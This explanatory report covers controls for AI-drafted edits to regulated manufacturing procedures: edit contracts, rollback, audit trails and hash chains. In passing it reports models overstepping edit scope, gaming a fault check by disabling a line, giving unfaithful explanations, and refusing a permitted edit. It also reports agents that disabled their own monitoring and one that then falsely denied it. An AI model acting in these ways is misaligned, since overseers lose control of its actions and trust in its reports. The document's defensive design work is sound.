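Suppose a site makes 500 changes a year, and an expert spends an hour reviewing each draft. Assume that 5 per cent of drafts contain one serious error, whether a person or a model wrote them, and that the expert takes 30 minutes on average to find it. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average search time. The expert would then find about 86 per cent of the errors with an hour of review per draft, and 63 per cent with half an hour. These inputs are illustrative, and a company would have to measure its own.

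Now suppose that a language model makes drafting so easy that staff produce 1,000 drafts a year.

| Situation | Minutes per draft | Review hours a year | Serious errors missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 drafts | 60 | 500 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 drafts, with more reviewers | 60 | 1,000 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 drafts, same reviewers | 30 | 500 | 18.4 |
| Same reviewers, half as many errors in the drafts | 30 | 500 | 9.2 |
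| Same reviewers, errors three times quicker to find | 30 | 500 | 2.5 |

With the same reviewers, the number of missed errors rises more than fivefold, because there are twice as many errors and half as much time to find each one. Using a model that makes half as many errors only halves the number missed. If errors were three times quicker to find, perhaps with a good diff, reviewers would miss fewer than they did before the extra drafts. The formula assumes that reviewers search steadily, so a reviewer at the end of a long queue may miss more errors than it predicts.

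In hospitals, AI-drafted replies to patients have created extra work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted replies to patients' messages. They used 19.4 per cent of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80 per cent that received no reply, which gave staff more to read. Even when doctors want a draft, they may spend longer editing it than they would spend writing the reply themselves, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

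Change control gives companies a simple way to limit reviewers' workload, because an assessed change request should exist before anyone starts drafting. If the model can draft only against such a request, the number of changes the site needs limits the number of drafts. Without this rule, reviewers may sign documents they have barely read, which is close to not reviewing them at all, as happened at Purolea.

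As drafts improve, managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews. Lijo calculates that checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below κ/(*c* − *R*), where κ is the time spent looking for an error, *R* is the time to fix it during review and *c* is the time lost if it escapes. If these are 5, 10 and 600 minutes, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. A company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that a model's error rate is below that threshold.

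A wrong mixing time could cause far more than ten hours of work. If it created 10,000 minutes of work, the threshold would fall to 0.05 per cent, and the company would need about 6,000 drafts without an error. At 500 changes a year, collecting them would take 12 years.

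## Whether software can confine an edit to what was approved

Software can reliably block an edit that breaks a written rule. It cannot determine whether an edit that follows the rules is correct, so a person still has to judge the new text. In tests published in 2026, edit contracts stopped every planted fault but also some legitimate edits. The tests used templates for papers and grant applications, not factory procedures.

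### Keeping the decision outside the model

The model proposes an edit, and an ordinary program admits it to the document system or rejects it, using fixed rules that the model cannot change. Telling the model to stay within limits is a weaker control. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that models often make wider changes even when they have the exact scope of an edit. A program that compares the old and new text can block such a change whatever caused it.

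This arrangement is also easier to validate. A model's drafts may vary, but the program always gives the same result for the same draft. A company can test the program like any other software, by feeding it thousands of faulty edits and checking that it rejects each one.

An edit that passes the check should still enter the system only as a draft for the quality unit to approve.

### How RevGuard works

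Jinkun Chen and colleagues at Dalhousie University and Meta built RevGuard to deal with lost edits when several people or agents work on the same files. Suppose someone asks an agent to change a paper's title. While the agent works, a co-author revises a section of the same file. The agent then saves the full text it read earlier, with the new title, and overwrites the co-author's revision. The title is correct and the file still produces a PDF, so nobody gets a warning.

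*RevGuard* (November 2026) defines an edit contract as C = (v, R, W, A, B, P):

- **v** is the base version, from which the edit must start.
- **R** and **W** are the files the agent reads and the files it writes.
- **A** is the set of files the edit may touch, which must include everything in W.
- **B** is a budget, the largest number of lines that may change.
- **P** is a list of passages that must survive word for word, each tied to a particular file.

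An edit then goes through four steps:

1. **Compile the contract.** One language model reads the instruction and the files and proposes a contract. A second model reviews it. Fixed code removes redundant or conflicting rules, and the software checks that every protected passage really occurs in the base version.
2. **Stage the edit.** The editing model prepares its change without saving it to the shared files. It can no longer loosen the contract.
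3. **Preview.** The software checks the staged edit against the contract. It also computes an identifier from the base version, the contract and the staged text.
4. **Commit.** The software saves only the state with that identifier. If the files have changed since the preview, the commit fails, and the agent has to start again from the new version or give up.

The last step suits regulated documents because a signature under Part 11 also applies to one exact version. An approver could sign the previewed text, and any later change would produce a different identifier.

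### A contract for step 14

For the change from 20 to 30 minutes, the contract could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| v, base version | Blending procedure, revision 7 (the approved version) |
| R, files to read | The blending procedure, the change request and the blending test results |
| W, files to write | The blending procedure |
| A, permitted files | The blending procedure |
| B, line budget | 7 changed lines |
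| P, text that must survive | "9. Mix for 20 minutes"; "Set the speed to 12 rpm"; "The operator shall stop the blender" |

The budget counts a replaced line as two changes, one line removed and one added. The edits to step 14, the revision number and the date therefore use six changes, and the new entry in the change history uses the seventh. The first protected passage includes its step number because the words "Mix for 20 minutes" appear in steps 9 and 14. Without the number, a model could change step 9 by mistake, and the software would still find the protected words in step 14.

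The software accepts an edit in which the model changes "20" to "30" in step 14, updates the revision number and date, and adds a line to the change history. This edit changes seven lines in the permitted file and keeps all the protected text.

If the model makes the same edit but also changes "shall stop the blender" to "should stop the blender", the software rejects the edit because a protected passage is missing and the edit exceeds the budget by two lines.

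The software rejects the model's edit, even though it is exactly right, because the company released revision 8 while the model was working. The edit starts from a version that is no longer in force, and saving it could erase whatever revision 8 changed.

This contract has two gaps. The software would accept "Mix for 13 minutes" in step 14, because the contract doesn't specify the new value. It would also accept an edit that left the date unchanged and used those two lines to shorten a cleaning time that nobody had thought to protect.

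A company can close both gaps for a change this small by protecting every line except the three that need replacing and adding a rule that step 14 must read "Mix for 30 minutes". But then the company has specified nearly the whole result and has little use for a model. Contracts are more useful when the model has to write something new, such as a clearer version of one confusing step. The company cannot specify the wording in that case, but it can still protect the rest of the procedure.

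### What the RevGuard tests found

The main test used 12 tasks in two projects written in LaTeX, a typesetting system that compiles plain text files into a PDF. Two editing models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task twice under each of three kinds of contract, which made 144 episodes. For each task, the test software planted a fault, such as the removal of a protected passage, after the model had prepared its edit.

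In the 144 episodes, no planted fault reached the saved documents, and the models completed the requested edit in 136 of them. An episode cost about eight cents on average.

Fixed code will always stop a fault that breaks a written rule, so the zero result mainly shows that the contracts contained the right rules. That is still useful, because models wrote two thirds of the contracts. In all 48 episodes with a model-reviewed contract, the contract gave the same protection as one written by the task's author.

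In a larger test, the researchers compared contracts with other ways of saving an edit, using 30 new tasks and three editing models. They later ran the same tasks with Git, the version control system most programmers use.

| Method | Tasks completed | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Patch without a guard | 46 of 180 | 132 |
| Patch tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
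| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract also reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Replacing the whole file also resulted in no saved faults, but it hardly ever completed the task. A company that tests safeguards should therefore count completed edits as well as blocked faults. The review by a second model made some contracts less restrictive without weakening their protection, but did not lead to more completed tasks.

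The larger test is formally inconclusive because the researchers had committed in advance to a claim that required a valid contract in every case, and one case did not produce one. In that case, the reviewing model twice returned a protected passage with extra escape characters, so the passage matched nothing in the file. RevGuard did not install the contract and stopped before any editing began, which was the safe response. After a repair, all 48 contracts in a follow-up test were valid, and the models completed 47 of the tasks.

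The results have other limits. The researchers planted the faults, so the tests do not show how many of a model's own mistakes a contract would stop. The main test had only 12 separate tasks, and the researchers failed to assemble a larger set that met their conditions. The editing models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably complete more tasks.

### Why a clean Git merge is not enough

Many organisations that keep documents as text already use Git. In a three-way merge, Git compares two edited versions with the version they both started from. It combines edits that affect different lines and reports a conflict if edits clash.

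The models reached the merge in 176 of the 180 cases, and every merge went through without conflicts. Git completed all 36 simultaneous-editing tasks, in which another change arrived in a different part of the file or after the preview. In the other 144 cases, it completed 17 tasks and saved a planted fault in 123.

Git checks whether two edits conflict, but it can't check whether the change request allowed them. If a model deletes a warning that nobody else is editing, the deletion merges without a conflict. A tablet maker could use Git to avoid losing a colleague's revision, but it would need a contract or a similar check to keep the model's edits within the request.

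### Small edits with automatic rollback

PatchWrite, which Weiwei Yang published in August 2026, applies the same, simpler rules to every edit. The model may replace one block of at most 40 lines. The software then compiles the document and checks the log for serious errors. It also checks that every citation and reported number appears in an approved source, such as the bibliography or the experiment's log. If a check fails, the software keeps the last good version.

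Yang first tested the mechanism with scripted repairs to 24 short manuscripts, each with eight different faults. An unrelated sentence about a model with 12 layers was unchanged after all 192 PatchWrite repairs and after none of the 192 whole-section rewrites. But Yang had scripted the rewrites to change "12" to "16", so this comparison shows only that the software keeps unrelated text when the repair is small. It does not measure how often a real model would alter that sentence.

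*PatchWrite* also reports tests in which models proposed the repairs. The software accepted 75 per cent of the proposals from Qwen3.7-plus. It rejected the rest because the model tried to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the edit format does not allow. Adding a sentence to the instructions raised acceptance to 100 per cent, but the share of accepted edits that fully removed the fault fell from about 94 to 85 per cent, because the model often disabled the faulty line instead of deleting it. A second model, Kimi K2.6, failed mostly on a different fault.

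When PatchWrite cannot get a valid small edit, it rewrites the whole section, which brings back the risk it was built to avoid. A company that copies this design for controlled documents should instead have the software stop and pass the request to a person.

The check on sources can also miss errors. In one case, Qwen replaced an invented citation with a real one that belonged to a different sentence, and the software accepted it. A similar check on step 14 would accept "Mix for 12 minutes", because the number 12 already appears in the procedure as the blender speed. To catch this, the check has to match each number to its unit and step.

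Yang suggests that the same approach might work for compliance documents but has not tested it. Yang works for Solus, which uses PatchWrite in its writing product.

*PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on models' own mistakes. Experts examined edits to 12 computer science papers. Fixed code controlled where each edit could go, checked cross-references and compiled the document, and a model reviewed the meaning of riskier edits. The experts judged 4 of 161 edits unsafe under these controls, compared with 61 of 254 when a model rewrote the papers without them.

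The two systems also differed in other ways, but a test on six of the papers isolated the effect of the checks. Without them, the share of unsafe edits rose from 2.9 to 18.1 per cent. In the main test, the checks blocked 17 per cent of the proposed edits, a substantial amount of work to redo or hand to an author. The system could also mark a problem as real but unsuitable for automatic repair, for example when the author would have to run a new experiment. A procedure editor needs the same option when a request to change the mixing time does not give the new time.

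### Locked fields and approved text blocks

A document's format can also limit an edit. A company can divide a procedure into fixed wording, fields with permitted values and places for free text.

Drug companies have an official example in the clinical trial protocol template that international regulators adopted in November 2025. FDA's *M11 Clinical Electronic Structured Harmonized Protocol (CeSHarP)* (2026) marks the text that should appear in every protocol, the fields that authors fill from a list, and the places where they insert their own words. Authors may not delete or modify the main headings, even if a section does not apply. The template covers only trial protocols, but a tablet maker could use the same structure for a manufacturing procedure and make the time in step 14 a numeric field that accepts only 15 to 40 minutes. Software would reject "300", but it would still accept a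 wrong value within the range.

Ordinary word processors can restrict edits in a basic way. In Microsoft Word, an author can put text in a marked field called a content control and prevent users from editing or deleting it. The lock on editing is off by default, and a program can switch it on or off through Word's programming interface. An agent that can run such a program could therefore unlock a field and edit it. The company has to deny the agent that permission or have separate software confirm that the locks and the text inside them are unchanged.

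Some formats store a warning once and insert it wherever a document refers to it. In DITA, a format for technical documents, an author can reuse a common warning throughout a set of documents, as Oxygen XML's *Managing re-use files* describes. S1000D, the aviation specification, has shared repositories that can hold warnings that several data modules use, according to the software company PTC.

If a procedure includes a shared warning by reference, a model that edits only the procedure never retypes the warning and cannot soften its wording. The model could still delete the reference or point it to the wrong warning, so a contract should protect the references too. The shared warning needs stricter control than an ordinary paragraph because it appears in many documents.

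*Copy-as-Decode* applies a similar idea to any text made up of lines. The model writes only the new text and gives the line numbers of the passages to keep, and software copies those passages from the original. With the correct line numbers, the software reproduced the intended result in all 482 test cases. When the researchers randomly shifted the line numbers by at most one, only about 15 per cent of the results were exact. Copying removes typing errors, but a wrong line number can still drop or repeat a step, so the company also needs to check the assembled document.

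### Edits that follow the rules and are still wrong

In the RevGuard follow-up test, one edit satisfied its contract but still failed. The model had to change a section heading, but instead it changed a comment near the top of the file that contained the same phrase. The edit stayed within the budget and preserved all the protected text, so the preview accepted it. Only the test's separate check on the result found that the heading was unchanged.

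A contract also cannot correct a bad change request. The blending expert still has to check that 30 minutes is right, but can give that check more attention if software has already ruled out changes elsewhere.

Edit contracts prevent invented content only in text the model is not allowed to change. If a contract lets the model write ten new lines, any of them could contain an invented requirement.

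### Contracts that block legitimate work

A contract can be too tight as well as too loose. In one RevGuard task, models had to replace a placeholder title, but the contract protected the whole line, including the old title and a note after it, so the requested edit would have broken it. One model refused to make the change. Another kept the old title in a comment to satisfy the contract, and failed the task.

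The same could easily happen with step 14. If the line reads "Mix for 20 minutes at 12 rpm" and the contract protects the whole line to keep the speed unchanged, the model cannot change the time either.

Even after a second model reviewed them, only 31 of the 48 contracts in the main test allowed the intended edit without unnecessary restrictions. Models completed 44 of 48 tasks under contracts written by the people who wrote the tasks and 46 of 48 under contracts written by models, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

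If contracts often block good edits, staff will probably start writing looser contracts. One remedy is to allow changes that are harmless but not required. *EditPPT* (Kim, Jung and Choo, 2026) does this when scoring edits to slide presentations, by labelling each object as one that must change, one that may change in specified ways, or one that must stay the same. For a procedure, page numbers and the table of contents could go in the second group.

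When a contract is too narrow, a person should widen it by amending the change request. The editing model should not be able to widen it, because it would then be setting its own limits. The company should keep the contract and the result of each check with the record of the change.

### Changes that spread to many documents

The new mixing time also affects the batch record and the training sheet. A contract that permits edits only to the procedure would prevent an agent from updating them, and the documents would contradict each other. Contradictions can also arise within a single document. *LEDGER* gave six models whole documents but let them change only the section named in each request, and the results were consistent about 56 per cent of the time. When the models had a map of which passages depended on which, the figure rose to 76 per cent.

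Someone therefore has to list every affected document in the contract. *DRILS* (Etezadi, Darif and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar task, identifying which requirements for car systems a change request would affect. The system found 87.1 per cent of the affected requirements on average, and 76.3 per cent of those it listed were correct. If a change affected eight documents and the system independently had an 87.1 per cent chance of finding each one, it would find all eight only about a third of the time (0.871⁸).

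A model's list is a good starting point, but a person who knows the process should complete and approve it before any editing begins. Settling the list first also helps to confine the edit. In one of the tests by Kim and colleagues, a system with separate components for choosing and editing slides altered nine slides it should have left alone, while a single agent with the same tools altered 98.

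The full system left everything else intact on more than 97 per cent of the slides it correctly targeted. It completed only 67 to 75 per cent of the tasks, depending on the model, and 56 to 67 per cent on presentations of more than 30 slides. Missing one slide was enough to fail a task. A company that updates 40 procedures at once should expect similar omissions and check that every document on the list has changed.

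The software should save the whole set of edits together or not at all. If it accepted the edit to the procedure but rejected the one to the batch record, operators could read 30 minutes in one document and 20 in the other. The document controller should also release the documents together.

Saving a set of edited documents together becomes harder as the set grows. If each of 40 documents has a 1 per cent chance of being revised by someone else during drafting, the chance that at least one base version will be out of date when the software tries to save the set is about 33 per cent (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). The company can reserve the documents while the change is open, or prepare new drafts of those that have been revised and review them again.

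For some changes that affect many documents, the company can approve a rule instead of a list of lines. Suppose a blender is renamed and the new name must replace the old one in 200 procedures. Ordinary software can make the replacement everywhere and produce the exact text the company should expect. A model can then look for exceptions, such as a record of past maintenance that has to keep the old name, and a person can decide each one.

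## What the audit trail must record

An audit trail normally records changes made by a person whom an investigator can question later. If a chemist changes the mixing time in step 14 from 20 to 30 minutes, the trail can record just a name, a time, the old and new values and a reason. The chemist can explain the rest, such as which test results they read and whether they considered 25 minutes.

A language model cannot fill in such gaps. If an investigator asks about an edit a year later, the model, which may be a different version by then, will generate new text with no memory of the edit. The company therefore has to save whatever an investigator might need when the edit is made.

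### Who is the author, and who signs

The audit trail should name both the person who asked for the draft and the version of the model that wrote it. If a company discovered that one version tends to turn "shall" into "should", it would want to find every procedure that version drafted, and it couldn't do so from a list of people's names. If the trail names only the model, or a shared account called "AI editor", nobody is responsible for the text.

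Separate fields for the actor, the system and the model solve this problem. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for log entries that includes all three. For step 14, the actor would be the author who requested the draft and adopted it as their own, and the model field would identify the exact deployment. When one agent passes work to another, the log entry needs a further field. The log format in *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) records which agent made the request and how much authority it passed on.

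A signature does more than identify a writer. The FAA's draft change to its circular on electronic manuals defines it as a mark an individual makes "to signify knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". An electronic signature also requires the individual's intent to sign. A model can put a name in a signature box, but nobody can hold the model to an obligation. Part 11 also ties every signature to one person.

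The term "digital signature" can cause confusion here because it refers to a cryptographic method that software can also use. The signer uses a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the key's holder and has not changed since. An editing system could usefully seal each of the model's drafts this way, but the seal would show only where the draft came from. The document system should store it apart from the approver's signature and never display it under "approved by".

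### Why the model's stated reason is weak evidence

Many editing tools have the model explain its changes, but the explanation may leave out what actually influenced the edit. Copying it into the "reason for change" field may therefore leave the record incomplete.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* that a model's explanations become "a fabricated paper trail" if they are not faithful. Researchers can test faithfulness by changing one thing in the input. In one example, the question is why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention that word. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the correlation between what changed the answer and what the explanation mentioned was near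 zero. Training raised it to as much as 0.664.

A second test adds the fact that the model cited as missing. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026), one model rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death, then chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death. In the first group of models, adding the missing fact changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. About 32 per cent of the specific claims that a fact was missing were false, because the profile already contained it.

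Larger models may give more faithful explanations. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which edits to a text would change their answers, and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often those edits did change the answer. None of these studies examined edits to procedures, and the leading models of late 2026 are much larger than the ones Cheah and Rastogi tested. Even so, a company cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is faithful.

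The recorded reason for a change should come from the change request and the people who assessed it. If the reviewer saw the model's explanation, the company should also keep it, labelled as model output, because it may have influenced the reviewer.

### Four ways to keep the record

The simplest record contains the approved text and the name of the person who signed it. A company can add the prompts it sent to the model and the outputs it received. It can also link every event, from change request to release, in a hash chain that exposes later alterations. The most demanding design adds everything needed to reproduce the model's output exactly. The table compares what an inspector could establish from each.

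| Inspector's question | Text and signer | Prompts and outputs added | Linked chain | Chain with exact replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did the procedure say, and who approved it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which words did the model propose? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which documents did the model receive? | No | Yes, if the prompts are complete | Yes | Yes |
| Did the checks come before the signature? | No | Only from dates that someone could alter | Yes | Yes |
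| Has anyone altered the drafting record? | No | No | Yes, with an outside copy of the latest fingerprint | Yes, on the same condition |
| Would the same set-up still produce this draft? | No | No | No | Yes, while suitable hardware exists |
| Was 30 minutes the right time? | No | No | No | No |

Recording only the text and its signer may be enough for a spelling correction. For step 14, an inspector could see who approved 30 minutes, but not that the model had also proposed shortening the cleaning time, a change the author noticed and removed. The company would want to know about that near miss before it let the model edit more procedures. Part 11 and Annex 11 would in any case require a document system to keep more information than this about changes to its records.

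Saving prompts and outputs would reveal a near miss. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system that suspects its note-drafting assistant of contributing to delays in following up abnormal lab results and scans. The health system needs to know which version was running, which instructions it had and how often doctors accepted its suggestions almost unchanged. But in many organisations those details are spread across supplier documents, settings and tracking tools.

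A linked chain puts the events in one place and in a fixed order. Its entries should have named fields, because free text is hard to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched an ordinary log for the safety check that had assessed a destructive command. The text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the right one. The researchers wrote the queries for this simulation themselves, but the advantage is plausible for any long log.

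**Exact replay.** Suzuki argues that stored outputs show what a system produced but not whether the validated system still produces it. Replay can check this, and it also lets an investigator change one input at a time. For example, the investigator could remove a test report and run the model again to find out whether the model relied on it. If everything else is identical, any change in the draft must come from the removal. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that even removing a comma can change a model's output, so a changed draft would not prove that the report was a sensible basis for the edit.

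Replay adds little for drafts, since operators follow only the approved text. Replay is more useful when an expert has relied on a model's check, such as a check that no other procedure contradicts the new time. For a change like step 14, the linked chain is probably the best compromise.

### What the records cost

An audit trail takes little storage unless the company wants to be able to replay the model's edits. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each entry took 512 bytes and about 48 millionths of a second to record. A site that makes 500 changes a year, with ten entries per change, would need about 2.6 megabytes a year. If each change also involved ten requests to the model, each 500,000 characters long, storing the prompts would add about 2.5 gigabytes a year. Replay also requires keeping the model itself and a machine that can run it. The model Suzuki used has 31 billion parameters,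 so each version would take up about 31 gigabytes at one byte per parameter.

Recording prompts raises privacy problems more than storage problems, because prompts may contain employees' names, a patient's complaint or a customer's confidential formula. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging information about a text in preference to the text itself, and redacting whatever text remains. For a controlled document, however, the full draft must be kept because an inspector has to be able to read it. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose keeping only a fingerprint of each text in the chain and storing the text separately, encrypted with a different key for each entry. An auditor then receives keys only for the entries under investigation.

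Destroying the key can also make a text unreadable without breaking the chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this satisfies data protection law. Whether it does depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining entries reveal. A company also must not destroy the key to a record it is legally required to keep. It is easier to leave personal data out of the prompt.

The log also records employees at work. If it shows that a reviewer approved 40 pages in 50 seconds, the company can see that its review process may be failing, but managers can also use the data to rank reviewers. Ojewale and colleagues argue that logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and that access to a log should be logged too.

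Most of the effort goes into making every tool log its events in the same format. Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source library to show that this can be done with few changes to existing software, though they have not measured the work it takes in a regulated company. Replay adds work because someone has to keep an old set-up running and test it occasionally.

### How a hash chain works

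A hash function, written H, turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing "20" to "30" produces a completely different fingerprint, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find a second text with the same one. A hash chain computes the fingerprint of each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), event(i))

The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h(0). Ojewale and colleagues use the word "GENESIS".

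The software must always convert an entry into the same bytes before computing its fingerprint. If one program writes the mixing time as 30 and another writes it as 30.0, the fingerprints will differ even though nobody has tampered with the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this with a data format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers.

For step 14, the chain could contain these ten entries:

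| i | Event | What the entry contains | Written by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request | Approved request to change step 14 from 20 to 30 minutes, with the supervisor's name and reason | Document system |
| 2 | Base version | Revision 7 and its fingerprint | Document system |
| 3 | Model and settings | Provider, exact version, route, instructions and settings | Editing software |
| 4 | Sources supplied | Fingerprints of the procedure, the request and the blending test results | Editing software |
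| 5 | Proposed diff | The new time, revision number and date, and a history line that reads "Mixing time optimised" | Editing software |
| 6 | Rule checks | The edit contract and the result: seven changed lines, all protected text present | Checking software |
| 7 | Human edits | The author rewrites the history line as "Step 14: mixing time increased from 20 to 30 minutes"; the repeated checks pass | Document system |
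| 8 | Reviewer | The blending expert's name and decision, and the exact diff on the screen | Document system |
| 9 | Signature | The quality approver's signature on the final text and on h(8) | Signing software |
| 10 | Release | Revision 8 takes effect, and revision 7 goes to the archive | Document system |

A real chain would be longer. It would include the production department's approval and an entry for every draft that someone rejected.

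Entry 7 repeats the rule checks because entry 6 covers only the model's draft. *RevGuard* enforces this through its identifier. Once the author rewrites the history line, the identifier no longer matches, so the software must check the new text before saving it.

Over a year, entry 7 also shows how often authors change the model's drafts. If they changed nothing in any of 500 drafts, either the model was extremely good or the authors had stopped reading closely. The company could plant errors in some drafts to find out which.

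A document system can also use the chain to enforce the process. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that each sector could define its own required entries, such as an approval before any deployment. A tablet maker's system could block the release of revision 8 unless entries 1 to 9 are all present and in order.

### What a later alteration would break

Suppose batches made under revision 8 fail, and someone adds the laboratory's report to entry 4 to make it look as though the model had received a warning. The fingerprint computed from the altered entry no longer matches the stored h(4), so a verification program reports the mismatch. If they also replace h(4), the new value doesn't match the one used to compute h(5).

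A forger could recompute every fingerprint from entry 4 to entry 10, but the approver signed the original h(8), and that signature will not match the new h(8). If the signature is cryptographic, the forger would need the approver's private key to replace it. An electronic signature that is only a password check and a row in a database gives no such protection, since a database administrator may be able to rewrite the row.

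Entries at the end of a hash-chained log are easier to remove undetected. If someone deletes the last of ten entries, the other nine still form a valid chain, because, as *BioFirewall* (2026) explains, every initial part of a valid chain is itself valid. The paper describes a system that screens genetic designs, but the point applies to any hash chain. The remedy is to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries where the log's administrator cannot change them.

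Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these weaknesses by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. A plain chain exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, and missed the change to the last entry both times. Sealing the entries in batches exposed those two changes as well. Neither method exposed a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each reader. Detecting a fork required a fingerprint published outside the system.

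Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Parties who can agree on a neutral intermediary can use a timestamping service, which signs a fingerprint together with the date. The researchers recommend publishing fingerprints on a public blockchain only when the parties have not agreed on an intermediary, although two of the three work at an institute for cryptoeconomics. Publishing would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a cheap network. A drug maker and its inspectors can normally agree on an intermediary in advance, so a timestamping service should be enough for them.

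### What a valid chain does not prove

A chain of records can pass every check and still preserve a wrong mixing time, for example if the change request asked for 13 minutes by mistake and everyone approved it.

The chain also does not show that the reviewer read the text. Entry 8 shows that the system displayed a certain diff and that the expert pressed "approve". The company could record how long the diff stayed open, but someone can leave a document on the screen without reading it. Whether the reviewer catches planted errors is better evidence of careful reading.

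Omissions from the log are the hardest problem. If an author works out the wording with a model in a private chat window and pastes it into the procedure, the log shows only a human edit. Bindschaedler and colleagues say they do not promise a complete record, because their recorder never sees an action that bypasses it. A company can reduce the risk by blocking other routes to the model on its network. It can also find missing entries by comparing the number of requests on the provider's bill with the number in the log, though this would not detect requests made from a personal phone.

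Ojewale and colleagues also warn that a sequence of events does not explain why something happened. If the blend fails after the time is changed, the chain shows that order, but someone still has to investigate whether the new time caused the failure.

The entries are also only as reliable as the software that writes them, so the model must not have write access to the log or to that software. AI agents can weaken their own oversight during ordinary work. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that two of OpenAI's agents did so in October 2026 and that one of them then falsely denied it.

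A separate service should copy everything that passes between the editing software and the model. The model's own account of its work can go into the log only as an output. If the same administrator runs the document system, the log and the verification program, that person can rewrite all three, so someone else should hold the outside fingerprint. Even then, earlier fingerprints protect only past entries, so someone who gains full control of the recording computer can still add false entries, and the chain will link them in the same way as true ones.

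### Keeping the record for decades

A procedure for making a long-lived device can remain relevant long after the document system, its supplier and the approver have gone. The chain of fingerprints is small and easy to preserve, but if the company loses the stored drafts and prompts, or their encryption keys, the chain will show only that certain texts existed, not what they contained. The company therefore needs separate backups of the texts and the keys, and someone should occasionally open an old record and verify it from start to finish.

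When a company moves to new software, converting an old procedure to a new file format changes its bytes, and so its fingerprint, even if every word stays the same. The company should keep the original file, make a readable copy, and add an audit trail entry with both fingerprints and the name of the person who compared the two files.

Exact replay is likely to be the first part of the audit trail to fail. Suzuki could not run the test system at all on an A100, a GPU from 2020, and concludes that records remain usable after their hardware is gone only if the outputs were stored. A company that sets up exact replay should therefore still save every output.

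Cryptographic methods also become less secure over time. In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same fingerprint under SHA-1, a hash function published in 1995. A dishonest author who could do this could prepare two versions of a procedure, have one approved and later swap in the other. If someone can work out an approver's private signing key from the public one, they can also forge the approver's signature on any text and backdate it.

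The usual remedy is to renew the evidence before the old method becomes unsafe. Suppose the approver signs revision 8 in 2026 and a timestamping service confirms the date. In 2036, experts warn that the signature method is weakening. The company gathers the procedure, the signature, the 2026 timestamp, the certificate that links the public key to the approver, and proof that the certificate was valid when the approver signed. It computes a new fingerprint of the whole package with a stronger hash function and obtains a new timestamp signed with a stronger method. It repeats this whenever the newest method starts to weaken.

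An inspector in 2050 can then work backwards. The newest timestamp is still secure and shows that the package existed on the date of that timestamp. The previous timestamp was still secure on that date, so it can be trusted too, and so on back to the original signature. One timestamp can cover thousands of records, so renewal need not be expensive. But the new fingerprint must cover the full texts. If it covers only the old fingerprints, someone who can produce two files with the same old fingerprint can still swap one for the other.

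Above all, a company should add the new timestamp before forgery becomes possible, because a later one cannot show whether a signature dates from 2026 or from last week. The company should therefore decide in advance who watches for warnings and who carries out the renewal. The original approver does not sign again, since that person may have retired and a successor's signature would record a decision the successor never made.
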